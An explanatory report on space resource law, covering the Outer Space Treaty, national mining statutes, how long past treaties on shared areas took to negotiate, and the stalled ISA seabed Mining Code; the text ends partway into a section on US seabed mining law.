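# Can treaties on space resources be agreed before automated industry claims them?

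## What rules apply to mining in space now?

Space resources are materials found on the Moon, asteroids and other bodies. They include water ice, metals and regolith, the loose dust and rock that covers the lunar surface. No state owns these bodies. The main law governing them is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which contains no specific rules on mining. Since then, several governments have passed their own space mining laws, and talks on common rules continue at the United Nations.

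Suppose a company lands a dozen robots in a crater near the Moon's south pole, where sunlight never reaches the floor and ice has survived. The Space Review's *Space mining* identifies water from such craters as the likely first target of space mining. The robots heat the regolith, collect the water and store it to make rocket fuel. The company needs permission only from its own government. No international body can license the work, refuse it or charge a royalty on the water. If a company from another country wants the same ice, no international court has automatic power to decide between them.

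This gap does little harm while nobody is mining in space. It would matter much more if robots could mine without people and build more robots from local material, because such an industry might grow faster than states usually reach agreement. Whether a treaty could come first depends partly on how much existing law already settles.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Four articles of the space treaties bear directly on the crater (United Nations, 2002).

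Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets all states freely explore and use outer space, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It requires that exploration and use be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but doesn't set out how to calculate that benefit or create a fund to pay it into.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of any part of outer space, including the Moon, whether by claim of sovereignty, by "use or occupation", or "by any other means". A government therefore cannot annex a lunar crater, even if it keeps robots there for twenty years.

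Article VI makes states internationally responsible for what their private firms do in space, and requires "the appropriate State Party" to authorise and continuously supervise them. The treaty does not define "appropriate". In practice a company deals with the state where it is based or from which it launches, so it has some choice of regulator.

Article IX covers conflicts between users. States must act with "due regard" to the interests of other parties and avoid harmful contamination. A state with reason to believe that its planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference with others must consult them before going ahead, and a state that fears interference may ask for consultation. The talks have no deadline and need not end in agreement, and the state planning the activity judges for itself whether it has reason to expect harmful interference. In the crater, the second company's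 government could ask for consultations, and the first government could hold them in good faith and then let the robots continue.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a company still owns its robots and anything it builds, wherever they are. Article XII lets representatives of other parties to the treaty, including rivals, visit installations on the Moon if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return.

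In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) consider the Outer Space Treaty weak but the best option available to date. Its 118 parties have no real means of enforcing it and no definitive way to resolve their disputes.

### Can a miner own what it extracts?

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriating the Moon. A mining investor would first want to know whether water taken out of the Moon still counts as part of it, and the text does not settle this. The drafters did not define "appropriation", "use" or "celestial body", and two readings of the treaty have developed as a result.

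On one reading, extraction is a permitted use. Article I expressly grants freedom of use, and using a place often involves consuming some of what is there. Article II bars national appropriation of "outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies", which are places, and does not mention resources or material removed from the ground. Its phrase "use or occupation" would therefore mean that using a site cannot give the user title to it. If the phrase meant that use itself was appropriation, Article II would cancel the freedom granted by Article I.

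The rival reading treats extraction as a form of appropriation. Its defenders point to the last words of Article II, "by any other means", which look designed to close loopholes. They argue that a company that digs out an ice deposit and sells it has permanently taken that deposit from everyone else, however the transaction is described in law. In their view, the word "national" does not exempt companies, because private title exists only where a state recognises and protects it, and a state that does so is disposing of something it was never free to claim. Article I also supports this reading. If use must be in the interests of all countries, a right to keep everything one extracts needs a justification that the treaty does not supply.

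Brian Israel, in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* (2019), sorts the opinions into three positions. The "preclusive" position is that nobody may use space resources until states agree to allow it. Some versions also require states to agree to share the benefits. Under the "constrained" position, states may not recognise property in a celestial body or in resources still in place, but nothing categorically forbids using material once it has been removed. The "maximalist" position would let states recognise title to the ground itself, and Israel knew of no state that considered this compatible with the treaty. He considers the constrained position an available interpretation. He had worked for the US State Department and then as general counsel of Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining company, so he was not disinterested, though he states the alternatives fairly.

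The constrained position has long been American policy. Israel traces it to statements by Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the State Department's legal adviser around 1980, and a later legal adviser, Brian Egan, repeated it in 2016. The Space Review reports that the US delegation has told the UN that not all states share its view, while insisting that its reading is the better one. Norway and Austria want negotiators to look at the rules for the deep seabed, which treat it as the common heritage of mankind, meaning that it belongs to no state and all states share in its benefits. Belgium asks for guarantees that profits will be shared fairly, and Ethiopia stresses equality among states.

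On the text alone, the permitted-use reading is probably a little stronger, because it gives effect to both articles. But the line between material in place and material removed is easiest to draw when a miner takes a small part of something large. It is harder to draw when a company processes a small asteroid whole, or mines an ice deposit that was the only reason to go to a crater, because owning the removed material is then close to owning the place. No tribunal has settled the question. Later practice may do more to settle it than legal argument, because under the general law of treaties the parties' agreed practice is taken into account in interpreting a treaty.

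### What national laws grant

Most of that practice so far consists of statutes, and the United States passed the first. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–90* (2015) allows American citizens, including companies, to possess, own, transport, use and sell any space resource they have "obtained", in accordance with the country's international obligations. The President must promote their right to work free from harmful interference and discourage government barriers to the industry. The law contains no procedure for licensing mining. Instead, Congress asked for a report within 180 days on which federal agencies should supervise the industry.

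This law seems to let Americans own what they mine in space, but not the land itself. Congress defined a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ", meaning anything non-living in its original place, and an article in The Space Review points out that land would fit this definition. However, the entitlement applies to what a miner has obtained, and in a closing section Congress disclaimed any assertion of sovereignty over, or ownership of, a celestial body. That section is only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion rather than an operative rule. In a more assertive 2020 executive order, printed with the statute in the U.S. Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization*, President Trump declared that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons. He also conceded that doubt about the right to recover resources had discouraged some companies.

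Luxembourg followed in 2017, after its Council of State had objected to an earlier draft, as The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* recounts. Article 1 of Luxembourg's *Law of July 20th 2017* consists of one sentence: "Space resources are capable of being owned." (The Space Review's English version has "appropriated", which is awkwardly close to the treaty's own forbidden word.) The remaining articles are mostly about supervision:

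- The operator must be a company with its registered office and central administration in Luxembourg, and must obtain a separate authorisation for each mission.
- It must submit a risk assessment with its application, and it is fully responsible for any damage the mission causes.
- Ministers withdraw an authorisation that the operator leaves unused for thirty-six months.
- The fee, between 5,000 and 500,000 euros, covers the cost of handling the application. There is no royalty on what the company extracts.

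Japan's law is more cautious about the source of ownership. Under the *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities* (2021), an operator files a plan that names the place, period and method of mining. It then acquires the material it mines by possessing it "with the intention to own", much as a finder acquires a thing that belongs to nobody. The government publishes the main details of each licence, unless doing so would unjustly harm the operator. The Act also includes a duty to work towards internationally harmonised rules and a promise to review the law as such rules develop, which would give Japan a basis for adapting it to a later treaty.

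The United Arab Emirates has the newest detailed rules of the four. Its *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023* requires a permit for extracting or using space resources and leaves the conditions to the cabinet. On 27 November 2025, the cabinet replaced its first set of conditions with *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations*, which gives an authorised operator the right to own, trade, store and use what it extracts. The country's space agency must also keep a database of the purposes, locations and duration of the activities it authorises, which it may use to determine "priority rights at the national level". This comes closer to allocating sites than anything in the other three laws, although the agency can only rank Emirati licensees against each other, not against Chinese or American companies.

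In all four countries, the government can promise that its own courts will treat the water as the company's property, but it cannot give the company the crater, keep foreigners out of it, or oblige other governments to recognise the title. None of the four has set up a payment to other countries. The Space Review therefore finds that investors still face legal uncertainty internationally after a decade of national legislation.

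More countries are passing or proposing space laws. Italy's 2025 space law covers resource use and requires operators to share benefits with developing nations (Opinio Juris, *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws*, 2025). Norway's parliament adopted a general Space Activities Act in December 2025, effective 1 July 2026 (Chambers and Partners, *Space Law 2026*). The Israeli government has proposed a law that would require permits for asteroid mining (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel proposes new law requiring permits for space exploration*). In October 2026 Étienne Schneider, the former minister behind Luxembourg's law, argued that Europe needs its own space resources law (Kriening, *Étienne Schneider on Why Europe Needs a Space Resources Law*, 2026).

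### How a treaty comes to bind anyone

An international regime would need to pass through seven stages. First, a body such as the UN General Assembly or its committee on outer space gives a mandate, agreeing that talks should take place and what they should cover. The UN's present working group on space resources has a mandate to study the existing framework and assess the benefits of developing it. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the group was due to hold the first of six planned extra meetings on 24 September 2026. Negotiation follows, and the outer space committee works by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a text. Adoption then fixes the wording, but none of these steps obliges a state to do anything.

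After a treaty is adopted, states sign it to show that they intend to join. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, normally after approval at home, which in the United States takes two thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and each treaty has its own threshold. The Outer Space Treaty needed five ratifications, including those of the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly adopted it on 19 December 1966, states began signing on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October 1967, less than ten months after adoption. The Moon Agreement, a 1979 attempt at rules for lunar resources that few states joined, took more than four and a half years to go from adoption to entry into force. The last step is to write implementing rules, the detailed regulations on matters such as fees, sites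 and inspections that officials need before they can apply the treaty to an actual mine.

These stages run one after another, so a year lost at any of them delays the outcome by a year. Meanwhile, the company in the crater answers only to its own government. Delay at ratification can be the most damaging, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. If a regime enters into force without the countries that launch the robots, it will not govern those robots. Amending the Outer Space Treaty would not solve this problem. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties, currently 60 of 118, accept it, and it binds only those that have accepted it.

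Diplomats can skip several of these stages if they settle for a non-binding agreement. Besides the UN's five space treaties, the General Assembly has adopted sets of principles as resolutions, which need no ratification and do not bind states as a treaty would. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes that the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for lunar activity with 70 signatories in August 2026, are also non-binding and do not amend the Outer Space Treaty.

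Such texts can still matter a great deal. When satellites began photographing the Earth, states argued over the practice much as they now argue over mining. Israel describes how a decade of talks ended in 1986 with a set of principles that the General Assembly adopted unanimously. The United States then wrote those principles into a 1992 statute, which made them binding on American companies. With space resources, by contrast, national legislatures have acted before any international agreement exists, so a future negotiator will have to deal with several sets of property rights that governments have already promised to their own companies.

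## How long have treaties on shared areas taken?

Seven treaties give a fair idea of how long states take to agree on rules for places or natural systems that none of them owns. The fastest took about three years from first proposal to entry into force, and the slowest took 27. In the two slowest cases, states spent far more time before and after the treaty conference than during it.

| Treaty | First proposal | Formal talks begin | Adoption | Entry into force | Years from formal talks to adoption | Total years |
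|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | May 1958 | June 1958 | Dec 1959 | June 1961 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1962 | July 1966 | Dec 1966 | Oct 1967 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Moon Agreement | July 1970 | Apr 1972 | Dec 1979 | July 1984 | 7.7 | 14.0 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) | Nov 1967 | Dec 1973 | Apr 1982 | Nov 1994 | 8.4 | 27.0 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | May 1981 | Jan 1982 | Mar 1985 | Sept 1988 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
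| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Mar 1985 | Dec 1986 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Agreement on high seas biodiversity (BBNJ) | Nov 2004 | Sept 2018 | June 2023 | Jan 2026 | 4.8 | 21.2 |

The dates of adoption and entry into force are on record, but the date of a first proposal depends partly on which event is counted. For the Outer Space Treaty, the table starts with a Soviet draft declaration of principles, which came four years before anyone drafted a treaty. For BBNJ, it starts when the UN General Assembly decided to set up a working group, and for the Montreal Protocol, when the Vienna conference asked for further talks. The UNCLOS conference voted on its text in April 1982, but states could not sign it until December.

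### The law of the sea, 1967 to 1994

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, gave a speech about the deep seabed. He wanted states to declare the polymetallic nodules there the common heritage of mankind. These lumps of metal ore lie beyond any country's jurisdiction, and at the time they seemed likely to yield large profits. Treves's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* traces the process from that speech to the finished convention.

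Committees and studies took up the first three years. In December 1967 the General Assembly set up a committee of 36 states, which spent 1968 writing a study. That December the Assembly considered the study and set up a 42-member committee to work on legal principles. A year later it asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments wanted a conference. In December 1970 it adopted a Declaration of Principles, which made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (the Area) and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Each step waited for the Assembly's autumn session, so the Assembly made about one decision a year.

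On the day of the declaration, the Assembly also called a conference on the whole law of the sea, a choice that probably added more delay than any other. The number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Pardo's speech, and most of the new ones had not joined the 1958 sea conventions, which the maritime powers had shaped. These new states wanted rights over the fish and minerals off their coasts. According to the United Nations (2014), the Assembly reasoned that the problems of the oceans were closely connected and needed to be considered as a whole. From then on, a deal on nodules depended on deals about fishing zones, straits, pollution and the width of territorial waters.

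Preparation took another three years. The seabed committee held six sessions between 1971 and 1973 and produced a report of several volumes, but no draft treaty. The new conference had no starting text comparable to the one by legal experts that the 1958 conference had used.

The conference itself opened in December 1973, and 160 states took part. They decided to proceed by consensus and to treat the whole convention as a package, so that a state could accept an article it disliked in return for one it wanted. Treves considers this procedure necessary but slow. The chairmen of the main committees did not produce a first draft until 1975, and it remained in separate parts until 1977. Six language groups then had to check that the official versions matched.

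Based on the session dates, delegations met formally for about 92 weeks in the nearly eight and a half years before the final vote, or roughly a fifth of the time. Informal groups also met between sessions.

By 1981, negotiators at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea had agreed on almost everything except seabed mining. The new Reagan administration then changed the American position on mining, and the conference gave up on consensus. On 30 April 1982 it adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

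The convention took another twelve and a half years to enter into force, nearly half the total. It needed 60 ratifications, and most industrialised countries stayed out because of the mining rules. Between 1990 and 1994 the Secretary-General held fifteen informal meetings with governments, which led to those rules being rewritten in July 1994. The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, twelve months after the sixtieth ratification, as its terms required.

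States settled mining last, although Pardo had raised it first. In the same period, they agreed much faster on a narrower issue, a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed. That treaty opened for signature in February 1971 and was in force by May 1972. Odunton (2012), then head of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which administers the Area, lists it among the results of Pardo's speech.

### The high seas treaty, 2004 to 2026

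UNCLOS contained little about marine life in waters beyond national jurisdiction. In November 2004 the General Assembly set up a working group to study the subject, and the group first met in 2006. For years its members disagreed about whether a new treaty was needed.

The hardest question, which resembled the one about lunar ice, was who should profit from the genes of deep-sea organisms. Companies can patent and sell products based on these genes. Many developing countries argued that the genes were the common heritage of mankind, so everyone should share the profits. Several countries with the ships and laboratories to collect them replied that the genes fell under the freedom of the high seas. In 2011 the working group put genetic resources into a package with marine reserves, environmental assessments and help for poorer countries. The Assembly decided in June 2015 to develop a binding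 treaty, more than ten years after setting up the group.

A preparatory committee worked through 2016 and 2017, and the treaty conference opened in September 2018. It held three sessions in its first year. The pandemic delayed the fourth from March 2020 to March 2022. The fifth broke off in August 2022 without agreement. Delegates finished the text at a resumed session in March 2023 and adopted it on 19 June.

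Countries ratified the BBNJ Agreement fairly quickly. IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* records that Palau was the first to ratify, in January 2024. The agreement reached the 60 ratifications it needed in September 2025 and took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. By then it had 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*.

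Deciding to have a treaty took about ten and a half of the 21 years, preparing for the conference took three, the conference took five and ratification took two and a half. The agreement is still not fully working. The United Nations has scheduled the first meeting of its parties for January 2027.

IISD counts nearly two decades of talks in the process, while Ackerson, in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, counts "over five years of negotiations" before ratification. Both are right, and they differ mostly because the longer count includes the argument over whether to negotiate.

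### Why some treaties took only a few years

Twelve states negotiated the Antarctic Treaty. All had worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint scientific programme, so they had a recent example of cooperation to build on. The United States invited the other eleven to talks in May 1958. Seven of the twelve claimed territory there, and some of the claims overlapped. The negotiators froze the claims, letting states keep them but not strengthen them while the treaty lasted. They also left minerals out of the text. Although all twelve signatories had to ratify the treaty, it entered into force within nineteen months of adoption.

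The Outer Space Treaty was also quick because its negotiators had agreed on much of it beforehand. Kolosov (1997), a Russian professor of international law, traces its beginnings to a General Assembly resolution of December 1961. The Soviet Union proposed a declaration of principles the following June, and the Assembly adopted one in December 1963. That declaration contained the rule of non-appropriation in nearly the same words as Article II of the treaty. Treaty talks began in Geneva in the summer of 1966, and a working group accepted the article at its sixth meeting, on 2 August, according to United Nations records.

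The 1967 Outer Space Treaty took about five years to negotiate, counting from 1962, when Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* says serious talks began. It adds that the talks could have lasted longer without American and Soviet support. Those two countries mattered far more than the other states on the UN subcommittee that negotiated the treaty, and both wanted an agreement. The subcommittee had only 28 members, according to *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Dembling, 1997). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, credits the 1963 nuclear test ban with easing Soviet worries.

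The treaty was also easier to negotiate because nobody had much to lose. No person had yet stood on the Moon, and no company was planning to mine it. Negotiations were quick partly because the negotiators could leave "appropriation" undefined and postpone the difficult question of what it meant.

That explanation does not work for the ozone treaties, because chemical companies had a lot of money at stake. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), were in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Kummer Peiry (2021), in *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations*, gives several reasons why states agreed anyway. Ozone loss threatened rich countries as well as poor ones, and the public could easily understand the risk of skin cancer. The United States had already banned CFCs in spray cans and did not want its companies to compete with foreign firms that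 could still use them. Producers could also earn money from substitutes, which became more widely available as the controls tightened.

The negotiators split the work into two treaties. The Vienna Convention, adopted on 22 March 1985 (UN Environment Programme [UNEP], 1985), set up a framework for research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two and a half years later, after only nine months of formal talks.

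The protocol saves the most time through its procedure for changing those limits. Under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten the controls on a chemical that the protocol already lists by agreeing an "adjustment" at one of their meetings. They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it also meets conditions meant to stop one group of countries from outvoting another. The new limit then binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN has notified them. For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and it took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996 (University of Oregon, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1995).

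Adding a new chemical, by contrast, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both methods at their meetings in 1990 and 1992, according to a United Nations handbook on the protocol. The quick method works because states accepted it when they ratified the original treaty, so it can speed up the second set of rules but not the first.

Voting can get round a delegation that blocks consensus, but countries that dislike the result may refuse to accept it. Negotiators on a plastics treaty had a voting rule in reserve but never applied it, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Those talks had produced no treaty as of April 2026, and the University of Sydney's *Too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) attributes much of the failure to states protecting short-term economic interests. The 1982 vote on UNCLOS ended the conference, but it produced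 mining rules that most of the countries able to mine would not accept, and the convention did not take effect for another twelve years.

### What larger samples add

Seven treaties are too few to separate these causes, so studies with more cases are useful, though most concern trade or pollution.

The clearest evidence on how the number of parties affects the length of negotiations comes from trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The talks lasted 28 months on average. They estimate that doubling the number of countries lowers the chance that unfinished talks will conclude in any given month by about 36 per cent, and that including countries from more than one region roughly halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. World trade rounds have also slowed as membership has grown.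 The first took six months with 23 participants, and the Uruguay Round took 91 months with 123. But the agenda also grew, so the extra countries cannot explain all of the delay.

Talks among many states are not always slow. In the 1990s, 140 states negotiated an agreement on fish stocks that cross into the high seas. They had UNCLOS as a base and a single subject to discuss, and they adopted the agreement in August 1995, after 28 months. It then took more than six years to get the thirty ratifications it needed to enter into force.

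*Post-Negotiation* (Spector, 1992) measured the gap between each country's ratification and the agreement's entry into force for 33 global environmental agreements. The average was 5.8 years. Agreements on a single issue averaged 4.75 years and those that combined several issues averaged 7.2, which fits the history of UNCLOS. The delays had also shrunk over the decades, to about three years in the 1980s. Some of that fall is probably an illusion, because in 1992 no treaty from the 1980s was old enough to show a delay of twenty years.

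Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured the time from each treaty's adoption until it took effect for each country. Across 61 treaties and 31 European parties, the average was 4.2 years. Treaties about the atmosphere took 2.5 years on average, and those about pollution of rivers and seas took 5.2. She left out UNCLOS because it was still not in force ten years after its adoption. Her average, like Spector's, includes only completed treaties, so it leaves out cases like this one.

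Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers a broader set of about fifty treaties. For those outside intellectual property, the median time from adoption to entry into force was just under two years. The organisation campaigns for new treaties on access to knowledge. Its list contains at least one wrong date, but correcting it barely changes the median. The median is lower than Spector's and Korula's figures partly because it covers only the time until a treaty first takes effect, while theirs include countries that join years later.

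An agreement's terms also affect how long it takes. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on many subjects, those with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. A plausible reason is that governments bargain harder over terms they may have to live with for good. Spilker and Koubi studied how 162 countries responded to 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify a treaty if it was "hard", meaning it had features such as strong dispute procedures, or if their constitutions required a supermajority in the legislature. The US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, has had UNCLOS before it since 1994 without approving it.

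### Do such treaties take decades?

Two of the seven treaties took more than twenty years from first proposal to entry into force, the Moon Agreement took fourteen, and the other four took less than eight. The median was 7.3 years. From the start of formal talks to adoption, the median was 3.2 years, and all seven took less than nine.

A different starting date can make just as much difference to how long a single treaty took. The United States first suggested an international arrangement for Antarctica in 1948, and most of the governments with claims there rejected it. If the count starts then, the Antarctic Treaty took 13 years instead of three. The Outer Space Treaty took less than a year and a half if the count starts in May 1966, when the Soviet Union asked for a treaty on celestial bodies. The end date matters too, as Odunton gives the UNCLOS process 15 years because he stops at adoption,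 while Malta's foreign ministry, in *How one Maltese diplomat gave the world the law of the sea*, gives it 27.

The median also depends on which treaties are counted. The ozone treaties restrict chemicals and do not govern a place, and excluding them doubles the median total to fourteen years for the remaining five. The table also includes only completed treaties, so any average of them is too optimistic as a forecast. Kummer Peiry points out that governments never began negotiating a global treaty on forests, despite international support for one.

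The three slow treaties, UNCLOS, the Moon Agreement and BBNJ, all had to deal with who would profit from a resource. The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty avoided that question, and the ozone treaties were about sharing a burden. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if dividing gains is what makes these talks long.

Negotiations on space resources would probably take as long as those for the slower treaties. Negotiators would have to address profits and existing national mining laws, and the UN's outer space committee now has more than 100 members, compared with the 28 that negotiated in 1966. But only a few countries can land machines on the Moon, and an agreement among them might come faster, as happened when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one.

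The most useful comparison with industry counts the time from when governments first take up the problem until the rules bind the countries whose companies are mining. By that measure, the law of the sea is still unfinished after 59 years, because the United States has not joined UNCLOS and the ISA has not finished the part of its Mining Code that would govern extraction. The BBNJ working group met for nine years before the General Assembly agreed to negotiate a treaty, and the UN's working group on space resources is still at the stage before such an agreement.

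## Why is the seabed Mining Code still unfinished?

The ISA has 172 members, offices in Jamaica and a budget of about $30 million for 2027 and 2028, but it has never authorised a commercial mine in the Area because it has not finished the rules for doing so. The states that wrote UNCLOS left most of the detail to the ISA, so negotiations continued at the new institution after the convention entered into force in 1994.

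### Twelve years of drafting

The ISA regulated exploration first, which was easier. It adopted regulations for polymetallic nodules in July 2000, for the sulphide deposits around hydrothermal vents in May 2010, and for the metal-rich crusts on undersea mountains in July 2012. These rules let contractors survey and sample a site but not mine it commercially. The ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

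Rules for exploitation, meaning commercial mining, have taken much longer. Work on them began in 2014, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a reporting service that covers UN talks. Nauru tried to hurry the ISA in 2021 by invoking a clause with a two-year deadline. When that deadline passed, the ISA's 36-member Council agreed on another two-year plan, as Trends MENA reported, and missed that deadline too.

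The Council did not have all the draft regulations in a single text until March 2024. It got through about a third of them in that month's two-week session and finished the first reading in the summer. A second reading took up both sessions of 2025. According to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* (2025), the text was still full of brackets at the end, which mark wording that states have not agreed on.

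In March 2026 the Council worked from a list of the hardest issues instead of going through the text in order. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records that members took environmental monitoring off the list as a sign of progress. By July they were arguing about it again, over whether independent experts should monitor a mine alongside the contractor. In March they also could not agree whether the regulations should cover only nodules or every mineral in the Area. The draft also refers to many technical standards, of which the ISA had developed only a few.

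Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports progress on several topics at the July session but no date for adopting the regulations. Instead, the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2026) asked its staff to draft a roadmap by 31 October, and members have until the end of December to comment. The Council plans to discuss the roadmap when it next meets, from 8 to 19 March 2027, so it is unlikely to adopt the regulations at that session.

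The Council met for only about four weeks in 2026, and the draft has more than a hundred regulations and several annexes. Delegates spend a lot of that time on small choices of wording. In July, for example, they debated whether a miner must take "all necessary" or "reasonable" measures to avoid damaging submarine cables.

### What states have not settled

**Environmental limits.** The ISA wants to limit the harm a mine may do, such as how much sediment it stirs up or how much noise it makes. To set these limits, scientists need a baseline, a record of what lives at a site and how much conditions vary there before anyone disturbs it. Such records have large gaps. Brazil told the Council in July that there was too little science to define some of the limits, and Ireland wanted additional limits for biodiversity and habitat loss.

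Contractors collect much of the baseline data during exploration. But Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the ISA's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, reported that many had spent far less than projected, which they blamed on the lack of exploitation regulations. The ISA therefore lacks data partly because contractors hesitate to pay for it before they know the rules, and this makes it harder for ISA members to agree on those rules. One draft annex would require at least 15 years of monitoring, which some delegates called unfeasible. Small-scale test mining could fill some of the gaps. The working group's plan would make it a condition of applying for a mining contract, but delegates still disagree about who would be exempt.

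**Royalties and benefit-sharing.** UNCLOS requires the ISA to share the financial benefits of mining equitably, so members must decide what contractors pay and who receives the money. Several delegations want predictable payment rates, but the ISA needs to be able to revise them once it knows how profitable mining is. Some also want contractors to pay for environmental damage, which would mean putting a price on ecosystems that scientists barely know. The ISA's Finance Committee is comparing direct payments to states with a "common heritage fund". The Pew Charitable Trusts, an observer at the talks, warned that applying to a fund for money could feel very different from receiving it by right.

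**Compensation for producers on land.** Seabed mining could lower metal prices and hurt developing countries that mine the same metals on land, and the ISA is supposed to assist them. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about a study that estimated land producers' losses at $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, which would far exceed the ISA's own revenue for that year. South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax. These are estimates for an industry that does not exist yet. If they are even roughly right, the ISA could not fully compensate the affected countries and still have revenue left to share.

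UNCLOS provides for an Economic Planning Commission to work on this problem. The commission is not yet operating, as the Pacific news service PINA reported in 2025, and in July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect the commission's members.

**Effective control.** Every private contractor needs a sponsoring state, which must make sure the company obeys the rules. This works poorly if the state has no real power over the company. The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, holds ISA contracts through its subsidiaries Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), sponsored by Tonga. If the parent company and the sponsoring state gave conflicting instructions, the subsidiary might well follow its parent.

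UNCLOS requires "effective control" by a state but does not define the term. Delegates argued for several sessions over whether control means regulating a company or having economic power over it. In July they made some progress by agreeing to look at the facts of each case, such as who can direct the company's decisions. The definition could determine which state must sponsor a company and who may use the areas the ISA reserves for developing countries. Some of those countries worry that proving control will be expensive.

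**Inspection.** A breach of the rules might happen several kilometres under water, beneath a ship registered in one country and run by a company with offices in another. Delegates have not agreed whether inspectors may interrupt production or enter offices on land, where a state has jurisdiction. Germany proposed sending monitoring data straight to the ISA instead of through the contractor, but others raised technical difficulties.

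Delegates also disagree about who can order a miner to stop in an emergency. Some think only the Council can, but it normally meets just twice a year. Others would let a compliance committee, the Secretary-General or a small group of Council members act between meetings.

### Consensus and the call for a pause

UNCLOS requires the Council to adopt these regulations by consensus, so a single member can block them. Chile also insisted in March that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Under that principle, the parts that states have finished cannot take effect early, as with the package deal at the UNCLOS conference.

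Consensus is especially hard to reach when members disagree about whether mining should happen at all. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, equal to about a quarter of the ISA's membership, had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. They include France and Germany, which both won Council seats for terms starting in January 2027. Arguing for a pause, Palau's president told the Assembly, in which all members sit, that the harm might be irreversible, that nobody understands it well, and that alternatives to seabed metals remain available.

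Nauru replied that UNCLOS provides no basis for a pause, and that caution does not justify an indefinite ban. Japan complained of prolonged delay, and China called on members to prioritise the regulations. Nauru's legal point has some merit, since UNCLOS sets up the ISA to organise mining. But UNCLOS also obliges the ISA to protect the marine environment, and a government can reasonably refuse to approve rules that it thinks fail to do so.

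A government that wants a pause has less reason to compromise, because it already has one as long as the ISA has no exploitation rules and nobody mines without them. Such governments aren't necessarily stalling. Germany and Belgium, for instance, help run the working groups that draft the text. States that favour mining have set conditions too. Russia wants the Economic Planning Commission in place before the Council considers the first application to mine, and the African Group wants standards on inspection and remote monitoring ready by then.

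### The American route around the ISA

The United States never ratified UNCLOS and has its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. Congress passed it in 1980 as an interim measure until a treaty regulated the industry, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Act, still in force in 2026, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters.

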